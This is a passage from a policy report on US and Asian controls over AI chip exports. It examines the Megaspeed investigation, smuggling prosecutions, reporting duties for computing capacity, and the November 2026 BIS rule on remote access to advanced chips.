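A supplier's refusal to sell binds only that supplier. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He has also asked whether NVIDIA's ban covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) notes that the official chronology does not answer that question.

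Trade records do not settle whether Megaspeed kept importing advanced chips after late July 2025. The New York Times found that shipments had stopped by then. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of imports, or around 136,000 chips, up to November 2025, according to Thairath Online. That is more than twice the earlier figure, but Bloomberg included Indonesian customs data, so the higher total does not prove that purchases continued.

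The Justice Department took the lead on the case after the June check and made it a criminal investigation. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has cited reports that Commerce then suspended its own administrative inquiry at Justice's request and imposed no interim export ban, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

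On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made public the disagreement over listing. He said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured it for months and that Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*. Bessent was defending his own side in the dispute, but if his account is right, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the State Department would have had three of the committee's five votes, a majority. In that case, either the proposal never came to a vote or Commerce, which chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, did not carry out the decision.

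BIS announced the listing on 23 November 2026, 517 days after the Singapore check. It named Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and a Singapore-based subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

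BIS had to name each affiliate because it had suspended a rule that would have automatically extended listings to majority-owned subsidiaries. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and Cantwell says it now runs through 10 January 2027.

The effect of the listing is disputed. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that McGuire doubted the listing could block AI chips at all, because it left out a footnote that BIS often uses to cover foreign-made goods, which include most NVIDIA chips. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever they were made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, since a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. A new rule had also required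 a licence for such shipments to the region since 19 November, so for these chips the main effect of the listing was to make refusal of a licence the expected outcome.

### Allegations and findings

The Megaspeed case combines three separate allegations. No authority has announced a finding that the company engaged in smuggling, though commentators often treat this as proven. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Justice Department had announced charges against the company when the chronology was published.

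| Allegation | Evidence reported | What the inquiries have established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips went on to China | Equipment in boxes; imports larger than the disclosed data-centre capacity | Suspicion in the US and Singapore; NVIDIA says it has found no proof |
| The company is under Chinese control, which would have made its purchases illegal | Its origins in 7Road; a shell company as owner; directors based mostly in China | NVIDIA's compliance team found no Chinese shareholders; US inquiry open |
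| False declarations in Singapore about server purchases | Police and customs investigation | Insufficient evidence against the former chief executive; investigation of the company and six other people open |

Singapore's police did give the former chief executive a stern warning, because they believed she had played down her role at Megaspeed.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba calls the listing of its subsidiary an error and says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

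All the chips could still be in Southeast Asia, with Chinese customers using them remotely. Megaspeed rented capacity to Alibaba, and such remote access was generally lawful at the time. If that is all that happened, Chinese companies used billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips without anyone smuggling them.

The December hearing produced little proof, but Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He blamed the supply chain, where the culprit might be a "customers' customers' customer", and denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted anything. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She made that accusation in an opening statement, and nobody has yet tested it in court.

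### What a standing monitor would have seen

A standing monitor with the four data sources described earlier could have had most of the warning signs in 2024.

| When | What the records would have shown | Power it would have justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first large shipment, June 2024 | A buyer recently split from a Chinese group with state owners; a seller whose parent is on the Entity List | Questions about ownership |
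| Mid-July 2024 | Purchases above the cumulative-sum alarm | Questions about sites and customers |
| During 2024 | A loan from an Alibaba subsidiary, with Speedmatrix's entire business as collateral | Questions about who controls the buyer |
| September 2024 | Equipment in boxes | A hold on further deliveries |
| By June 2025 | Obstruction of NVIDIA's inspections | Refusal, if the hold had not settled the matter |

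The July date assumes the earlier alarm settings, spending spread evenly over the first three months, and a price of $31,250 per chip. On those assumptions, Megaspeed would have passed 5,500 chips, enough to set off the alarm in its first month, about two weeks after the June shipment. Any large new cloud company would also have set off the alarm, so it would have been informative only in combination with the ownership records.

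The loan would not appear in a chip registry. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* cites a Financial Times report for it, and the security interest appears in corporate filings. A lender with a claim on a company's entire business may have considerable influence over it without owning any shares, so a monitor that checked only shareholders could have missed this connection.

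The September visit was the best chance to act. About $1 billion of equipment had arrived, and roughly another $1 billion came over the next nine months, or about 32,000 chips if the price stayed the same. A hold could have stopped those deliveries while the official recorded serial numbers and returned to check that the boxed chips were in use. It might also have penalised an honest buyer. Huang told the Senate that data centres often leave chips in boxes for weeks or months before installing them. A first hold of 30 days might therefore have been too short to establish whether the buyer was honest, and under the limits suggested earlier, a judge would have had to agree to extend it.

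Megaspeed would probably never have set off a trigger designed to detect market concentration. Its purchases were almost 2% of NVIDIA's worldwide data-centre sales for a year, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office. The case provides no evidence that the chips trained a dangerous model.

### Missing information or unwillingness to act

Both contributed to the delay, but at different times. Until June 2025, BIS lacked important facts. It asked NVIDIA for sales records about eight months after finding the boxes. A monitor that received ongoing sales reports would have had those records before the visit and could have compared them with the number of chips in the building.

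Investigators in different countries also lacked each other's evidence. CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* cites a source who says Washington gave Singapore no substantive assistance. Singapore's government says the US server maker Supermicro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore, which had the best access to Megaspeed's staff, therefore had trouble getting documents from the US side.

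A lack of information explains much less of the delay after June 2025. By then BIS had visited Megaspeed, interviewed its chief executive and asked for NVIDIA's sales records. The New York Times reported on the boxes, the 7Road connection and the shipments from Inspur's subsidiary that October. When BIS listed Megaspeed 13 months later, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim to have proved any, a case it could have made in 2025.

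Prosecutors can have good reason to want a listing delayed, since it may lead a suspect to destroy evidence. That argument was weak after June 2025, because Megaspeed had already learned of the investigation from the interview. Commerce might also have thought that NVIDIA's own ban made a listing less urgent, or that the evidence was too thin. But it hasn't published a reason, and it listed Megaspeed in November 2026 after weeks of political pressure, without announcing any new evidence.

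Diplomacy is the better-supported explanation. Eastland and Diaz report that President Trump said his commerce secretary had been careful not to upset China. Reuters had reported in June 2026, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, that the government was keeping more than 100 other flagged companies off the list to avoid tension with Beijing. Commerce added no one to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, and a pause that long is hard to attribute to doubts about one company's boxes.

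With continuous data, the first serious inquiry would probably have started most of a year earlier, but officials would still not have had to use the Entity List. In November 2026, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a more direct remedy, a bill that would have made Commerce decide on Megaspeed within 30 days and restricted sales in the meantime. A general rule of that kind would make inaction visible, because officials who did not want to list a company would have to refuse by a known date. They could still refuse for diplomatic reasons, and a president may be entitled to make that choice.

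### Cases that reached the courts

Seventeen people face charges from six investigations into chip smuggling, according to the joint statement of November 2026. In the published cases, enforcement is slow even when investigators find the goods.

In a Texas case, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, each carrying up to eight chips, from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. The Wire China reports that the man behind the purchase told Lenovo's compliance staff the chips were for a user in the United States, when the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected them in North Carolina that November, and they went through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, 13 months after the chips were collected. In that time, 480 H100s running at 40% utilisation could have performed about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly two-thirds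 of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

An order of 480 chips would not have moved the cumulative sum above zero. The false claim about a US user also made the purchase look like a domestic sale. A registry would have had a better chance of catching this, because Hao Global would have had to declare where the chips were, and an inspector could have gone there to check.

Police arrested four more people in November 2025 (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Prosecutors allege that the group exported 400 A100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, between October 2024 and January 2025. The charges came 10 to 13 months after the shipments.

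In a third case, prosecutors have charged Supermicro executives and employees over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, about 230 times the value of the Hao Global order. Some of the restricted chips allegedly reached Alibaba through an entity in Thailand with government links, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro-tied execs used Thailand government entity to ship Nvidia AI GPUs*. If the allegations are true, smuggling is not limited to small resellers far down the chain. It can also involve a server maker's own staff, who prepare some of the records a monitor would rely on.

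### Paying for tips

People inside a company may notice false paperwork long before an inspector does. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that Singapore's separate fraud case over server sales began with an anonymous tip. Police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The minister responsible said the case was unrelated to the suspected evasion of US export controls.

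The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay for such tips in the United States. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025, and the Senate passed it in May 2026. As introduced, it would create a programme at BIS that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to and protects them from retaliation. A fine the size of Bosch's would bring a reward of $3.6 million to $10.8 million.

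The House of Representatives must also pass the bill for it to become law. Eastland and Diaz do not name it among the export bills on course in late November to join the annual defence legislation. They name the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

Rewards for informants would help most where employees of a seller or data centre know of a fraud. They would do less to shorten a delay like the one in the Megaspeed case after June 2025, when the government already had suspicions. If the reward depends on a fine, an informant also gets nothing when officials decide not to pursue the case.

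### The smuggling that leaves no case

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are much larger than the counts in most prosecutions. According to Epoch AI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that the volume was still fairly low but would grow. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts the chips that get through, so CNAS had to work from indirect evidence, such as reports of individual smuggling deals.

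In a newer study, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS (2026) says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume because they include only chips named in public documents. They therefore don't show whether the CNAS estimate was too high.

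The Hao Global order and the 400 A100s together come to at most 880 chips, which is 8.8% of the lowest CNAS figure and 0.6% of the central one. The $2.5 billion in sales alleged in the Supermicro case would amount to about 74,000 chips at Megaspeed's average import price of about $33,800 per chip. That is more than half the central estimate for 2024. The comparison is rough because the alleged sales may not all have taken place that year and the price covers different models. Still, one undetected scheme of the same size could involve more chips than all the small cases that prosecutors have brought.

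A rise in prosecutions could therefore mean more smuggling or better detection of the same amount. The long delay before charges makes the trend harder to interpret, because many shipments from 2026 would not appear in court before late 2027 even if investigators already knew about them. The cases are also a biased sample, because clumsy smugglers get caught more often. A monitor that based its triggers on their methods would be better at catching other clumsy smugglers than careful ones.

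Criminal cases also provide no evidence about the honest buyers that a stricter system would have delayed. To measure its false alarms, a standing monitor would have to follow up the orders it released as well as those it refused. It could also inspect a small random sample of buyers that had raised no alarm. If 300 of these inspections found all chips accounted for, the monitor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those buyers were missing chips, provided the inspectors could recognise a diversion.

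## Rules in practice: duties to report computing capacity

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, applied to large computing clusters in the United States even if no chip crossed a border and nobody suspected the buyer of wrongdoing. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of the most powerful models also had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

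The order set thresholds that applied until the department chose its own:

- For training, more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.
- For clusters, a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre, with the machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold equals about 101,000 H100s if officials count 16-bit operations. An H100 can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so counting those would halve the number of chips. The order didn't specify which to count, although the choice changes the cost of reaching the threshold by about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices.

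A company with 50,000 H100s could have stayed below the cluster threshold, measured in 16-bit operations, and completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. It would have had to report that run under the training threshold. But a company that bought 90,000 chips to run finished models would have had nothing to report, and neither would one with 60,000 chips at each of three sites. The order was therefore better suited to finding dangerous AI development than to measuring concentration, which depends on each owner's total computing capacity.

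### Quarterly reports that never began

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register. Every quarter, companies would tell BIS about any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer them.

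A company that planned well ahead would have given BIS between three and six months' notice. A cluster due on 1 October would appear in the notification of 15 April, while one due on 20 October would fall outside the six-month window and first appear on 15 July. Either date would leave enough time for a three-month review. But BIS could get no advance notice of a quick deal. If a company ordered chips on 20 April for delivery on 1 July, its next notification would be due two weeks after the chips arrived, and BIS might not get detailed answers until mid-August.

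BIS also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Without that condition, a company could not have avoided the duty just by spreading linked machines across neighbouring buildings.

The duty applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. A cloud company that owned the chips would clearly have had to report them, while a developer that rented them would probably have reported only its training run. This would have avoided double counting, but BIS would have had to ask who the cloud company's customer was. BIS's questions had to cover certain topics, all of them about AI models or national security risks. These did not specifically include the location or computing power of clusters, which the order had required companies to report,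 but BIS could have added questions about them.

The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 2% of the extra hours the government expected companies to spend on the FTC's expanded merger form.

A greater weakness was that BIS could do little with the answers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. BIS wanted to know whether AI models were safe enough for military use, whether adversaries might misuse them, and whether the government needed to stimulate their development. The proposal gave BIS no power to pause, refuse or set conditions on an acquisition. If a notification in April had revealed a dangerous project planned for October, officials would have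 needed another law to stop it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which is based on a text from November 2024.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

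A second proposal concerned rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January, proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers' large training runs. It did not cover US customers, so it could not have shown how much computing capacity the large American AI developers were renting.

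Cloud companies had no common standard for identifying customers. They normally collected an email address and a payment method, according to comments that BIS received on an earlier outline of the rule. Some commenters thought malicious users would easily get around identity checks, and others expected honest foreign customers to move to providers outside the US. Both objections are weaker for large clusters than for small accounts, because a customer who wants 10,000 H100s usually has to negotiate a contract, and few other providers have that many available. False statements could still work, as they did in the Hao Global case.

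A cloud company would have had to report a training run if it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could lead to one. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness, such as refusing to look at obvious signs. The standard would not have covered a run split between providers that honestly did not know about each other's share.

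The interim threshold for these reports was also narrower than the one for US developers. A foreign customer's training run had to both exceed 10²⁶ operations and use a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, while either condition was enough to trigger the domestic duty. A foreign customer that rented 50,000 H100s for 58 days would have met only the first condition.

Unlike the quarterly reports, the cloud proposal included a power to intervene. After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could bar or restrict the accounts of a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could also act against customers in a country where such activity was common. This resembles the power to suspend a service in the design studies, but the amount of compute a customer rented would not have been a reason to use it.

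The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists it as not yet enacted, based on a text from March 2025. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to require training reports and checks by resellers. The identity checks and account restrictions rest on an earlier order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021. They also depend on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which he has extended to 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The Commerce Department may therefore still be able to finish that part of the rule.

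### The EU's duty to notify a model

The reporting duty in the European Union's AI Act is in force, but it covers models rather than computing capacity. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and information, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market.

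None of this requires a buyer to report chips. A company could buy 101,000 H100s and install them in Europe, and under this duty it would not have to notify the Commission until it trained a model or planned to. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. If the company kept training and notified the Commission two weeks later, the run would by then have used almost six times that amount.

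An honest developer should give earlier notice, because it normally knows the size of a large run before the run starts. The Act is therefore useful for watching developers that declare their plans, but much less useful against one that hides them, since the Commission gets no independent count of that developer's chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats finding chips and checking how their owners use them as separate tasks, the second of which depends on the first. Inspectors would locate the compute, exclude sites that could not support a large run, and then check the rest. The EU has a rule for checking use but no chip registry for finding the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors could not safely exclude every site too small to do so alone.

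Other laws also tend to base their duties on the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As enacted, it requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to report chip purchases. China requires companies to register certain algorithms and generative AI services with its internet regulator, depending on the service they offer to the public. The UK does not appear to have a general duty to report large training runs or large chip purchases.

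### Malaysia's exit permits and missing import records

Malaysia has focused on the movement of chips. Its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 covers the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of strategic goods (The Star, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*, 2025). In March 2025, its trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips into the country (Fortune, 2025).

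Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through it, but not to import them (The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The permit gives the government a chance to stop a shipment before it leaves, but a smuggler would probably not apply for one. Although lying to customs about the goods is a serious offence, officers still have to discover the lie.

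With import records, officials could count the country's chips and notice any that were missing. Malaysia cannot yet do this reliably. The current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of the importers. Malaysia has access to the buildings, but the United States has better access to the sales records, a split that also arose in the Megaspeed case.

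Johari had announced a remedy on 12 November that would require data centres to disclose where they are, who operates them, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), Malaysia will put this duty into law, while *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes the government as still considering it. The second description seems safer, because the Digital Ministry does not expect to present its data-centre bill until 2027 and still needs the government's approval.

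The disclosure would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The disclosure would help detect diversion, but it would understate Malaysia's total computing capacity if data centres also used other AI chips.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysian rules do not require data centres to identify their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The trade ministry says it is now collecting customer information, but some operators may not have it. Colocation companies house and power machines that belong to their tenants, so they may not know who rents those machines remotely. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, for example, was a tenant with its own servers.

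Electricity records could expose a site that claims to have thousands of chips but uses almost no power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains that they are a poor way to count chips, because models differ and few chips draw their rated power all the time. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Assuming for simplicity that power rises in line with the workload, 10,000 H100s at 70% of their rating use 4.9 megawatts, the same as 7,000 at full power. An owner could therefore remove 3,000 chips and run the rest harder without changing the electricity bill. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would notice the missing chips, but Johari did not say whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections.

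The Speedmatrix case also shows that information is of little use without a legal power to act on it. On 12 November, Johari said he could not see what law would justify an investigation if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. The next day, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips had been exported and, if so, whether lawfully. It also said that its routine visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant had not cleared the company.

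### Singapore's claim to track deployment

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November 2026 that "use and deployment of these chips in Singapore are tracked" and that the government knew exactly how data centres there deployed them. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, includes the quotation but does not identify a law that requires companies to supply the information or explain how often they must update it. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Singapore has a working registry or relies on occasional surveys.

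Tracking every chip inside Singapore would still cover only a small part of the chip sales recorded there. Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's reported chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures. Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The government would need records from the sellers and the destination countries to track these chips. Wong offered to facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore, which would help most with chips that are in the country.

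### Purchases for use in the United States

The table compares the duties by what triggers them and what an authority can do next. It omits Singapore because the trigger and deadline there are unknown.

| Duty and status | Trigger | Who reports, and when | What the authority may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS quarterly reports; never began | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | Developer or cluster owner, every quarter | Ask questions |
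| US cloud proposal; apparently unfinished | Foreign customer's account or large training run | Cloud company; identity checks for accounts, reports on learning of a run | Bar or restrict accounts linked to malicious cyber activity |
| EU AI Act; in force | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer, within two weeks | Demand information; restrict or withdraw the model |
| Malaysian permit; in force | US AI chips leaving or passing through the country | Exporter or carrier, before shipment | Refuse the permit |
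| Malaysian disclosure; planned | Imports of chips under US controls | Data centre, on a continuing basis | Not yet specified |

None of these duties combines a report at the time of purchase with a power to stop the purchase. In the United States, companies appear to have no general duty to report a large purchase for use within the country. A domestic sale needs no export filing, and the merger rules exempt new goods whatever their value. The cloud proposal covered foreign customers. Listed companies publish their capital spending, but those totals mix chips with buildings and other equipment.

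The export rule of November 2026 has made the gap more obvious. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), US-headquartered companies can send chips to Malaysia and four other countries without the licence the rule otherwise requires, if they meet reporting requirements. If the same company installs the same chips in Texas, that rule does not require a report. Most of NVIDIA's revenue comes from customers with US headquarters, so a large share of the market could go unreported.

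BIS might be able to fill part of the gap without a new executive order. It conducted the January 2024 survey under the Defense Production Act, which does not depend on Biden's order. BIS could send another survey as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force. But a survey would show capacity at only one point in time, and a future president could stop the surveys. Congress could create a more durable reporting duty, with a deadline tied to the signing of a contract and a separate legal basis for a hold.

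The old cluster threshold would need revision for that purpose, because it was about the size of a leading site in mid-2024 but only about 7% of the capacity Epoch AI forecast for the largest site in 2026. The threshold for concentration has to rise over time while the threshold for dangerous AI development has to fall, so no single figure would suit both.

Even a much lower threshold would do little about diversion. Hao Global's supposedly domestic order was less than 1/200 of the 2023 cluster threshold. To catch an order like that at the time of purchase, the monitor would need reports from small domestic buyers, which would raise the number of reporting companies far above BIS's maximum estimate of 15.

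## Rules in practice: the US rule of November 2026 on remote access

One US rule combines a duty to disclose with a power to stop the deal, but only for chips outside the United States. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site rents a large amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. It is an interim final rule, so it became binding when it was published on 19 November 2026, while BIS accepts public comments until 19 January 2027.

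The rule targets Chinese companies that go abroad to rent chips they cannot lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced US AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. BIS says that rented computing power could train or run models that help a foreign military develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. The rule therefore deals with barred users, and with dangerous AI development only when those users are behind it, but does not address concentration.

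### Twelve million TPP, and whose chips count

The licence requirement starts when a data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

The threshold equals about 758 H100s, as calculated earlier. According to National Law Review, 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, or 223 B300s, exceed it. Because the threshold is fixed, the number of chips it allows will keep falling as chips improve.

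Half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market. That half would draw more than 900 times as much power as 758 H100s, assuming 1,000 chips draw one megawatt. It also includes ordinary servers, so this is only a rough estimate of how much computing power the rule might affect.

Lawyers differ in how they describe the count towards the threshold. WilmerHale adds up the access of all covered companies at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount provided to one such company. If 20 Chinese start-ups each rented 40 H100s from the same data centre, their combined 800 chips would exceed the threshold on the first reading, but on the second, each company's 40 would fall far below it. The first reading fits the rule's references to "companies" better.

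The rule also counts capacity across "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the sites need not be near each other. This stops an operator from splitting a customer's chips between two of its own buildings, but it works less well when the buildings have different owners. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and try to spread one training run across them. Running the chips as one system might make the sites linked, but a provider that didn't know about the other nine would have no reason to apply for a licence.

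### An example with 800 chips

A data-centre company has two linked sites in Germany. Covered companies rent 400 H100s at each, and the operator orders more chips.

- 400 + 400 = 800 chips.
- 800 × 15,824 = 12,659,200, or about 12.66 million TPP.
- 12.66 million is more than 12 million, so a supplier that knows about the rentals needs a licence.

The operator could get below the threshold by renting 43 of the chips to someone else. Other changes to the example have larger effects:

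| Change | Licence under the data-centre control? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sites are not linked | No | Each provides about 6.33 million TPP |
| The operator has its headquarters in the United States | Yes | The control has no exception for US operators abroad |
| Both sites are in Texas | No | The control covers only foreign data centres |
| The renter is a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company | Yes, if the supplier has reason to know | The rule covers access "for" a covered company |
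| The chips only run product recommendations | No, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS | Exclusion for commercial recommender systems |
| The operator will not describe its customer checks | Yes, unless the supplier resolves the doubt | The rule presumes that the supplier knows |

The Texas case is the largest gap. According to National Law Review, chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover renting them. A Chinese company could try to rent 800 H100s in Texas instead of Germany. The proposal that would have made US cloud companies identify their foreign customers remains unfinished.

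The recommender exclusion covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and they may not generate new content. Online retailers and social media companies use such systems, but the same chips can also train a language model. An invoice wouldn't show how the chips are used, so someone would have to check the operator's logs.

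### What the supplier has to know

The rule uses the same broad standard of "knowledge" as the proposal for cloud companies, but it also specifies what a supplier must do before it can say it did not know. A supplier, such as a seller of servers, must obtain the checks that the data centre makes on its own customers, and those checks must cover indirect ownership and control, according to a note quoted by Holland & Knight.

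If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt before it ships. This is sensible because a supplier no longer gains by not asking. But the rule still depends on truthful answers. In the Texas smuggling case, Hao Global gave Lenovo's compliance staff a false answer about the user, and a data centre could do the same with well-made customer files.

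The checks also give the chip supplier commercial information about the data centre. Under this rule, the data centre has to satisfy its supplier, and even a summary of its customer checks could reveal its main clients. NVIDIA has agreements with other companies that rent out computing power and compete with the data centre. In the design proposed earlier, customers' names would stay with the cloud company until a monitor raised an alarm.

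Contracts signed before November 2026 may not help operators comply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing capacity contracts may not give an operator the information it needs about its customers' customers, or enough protection if a service has to stop. An honest operator could fail the check because its largest customer had no contractual duty to provide that information.

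### When the use changes after delivery

Suppose the two German sites served local car makers when the chips arrived, and the operator rented the chips to Chinese companies a year later. The chips would stay in Germany, but BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

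Suppliers must warn recipients about this duty in advance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* says the warning applies to transactions that go ahead without a licence on or after the effective date. The warning makes it harder for an operator to claim later that it didn't know about the duty, but BIS doesn't learn from it that the customers have changed.

A data centre that was already providing a significant amount of computing power to covered companies when the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so if BIS is slow, the operator must either cut off those customers or risk "future export restrictions", the only penalty named in the provision. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition such a licence would lift and doesn't define "significant"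 for this purpose, although BIS seems to have 12 million TPP in mind.

BIS can also act first, by telling a company in an "is informed" letter that specified items need a licence because the risk of a restricted data-centre use is unacceptable. It can do the same for many companies at once by amending the regulations. After such a letter, the supplier needs a licence whatever it knew about the rentals. This power is the part of the data-centre control closest to a standing monitor's hold, but it blocks the sale until the supplier gets a licence, whereas the hold proposed earlier would end after 30 days.

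### The older control behind the new one

In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. Many companies thought this covered purchases but not rentals. BIS now says the wording always covered cases where such an entity was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the total compute.

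The two tests catch different sites:

- A site has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company. That is about 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but it is 60% of the site's compute, so the older control applies.
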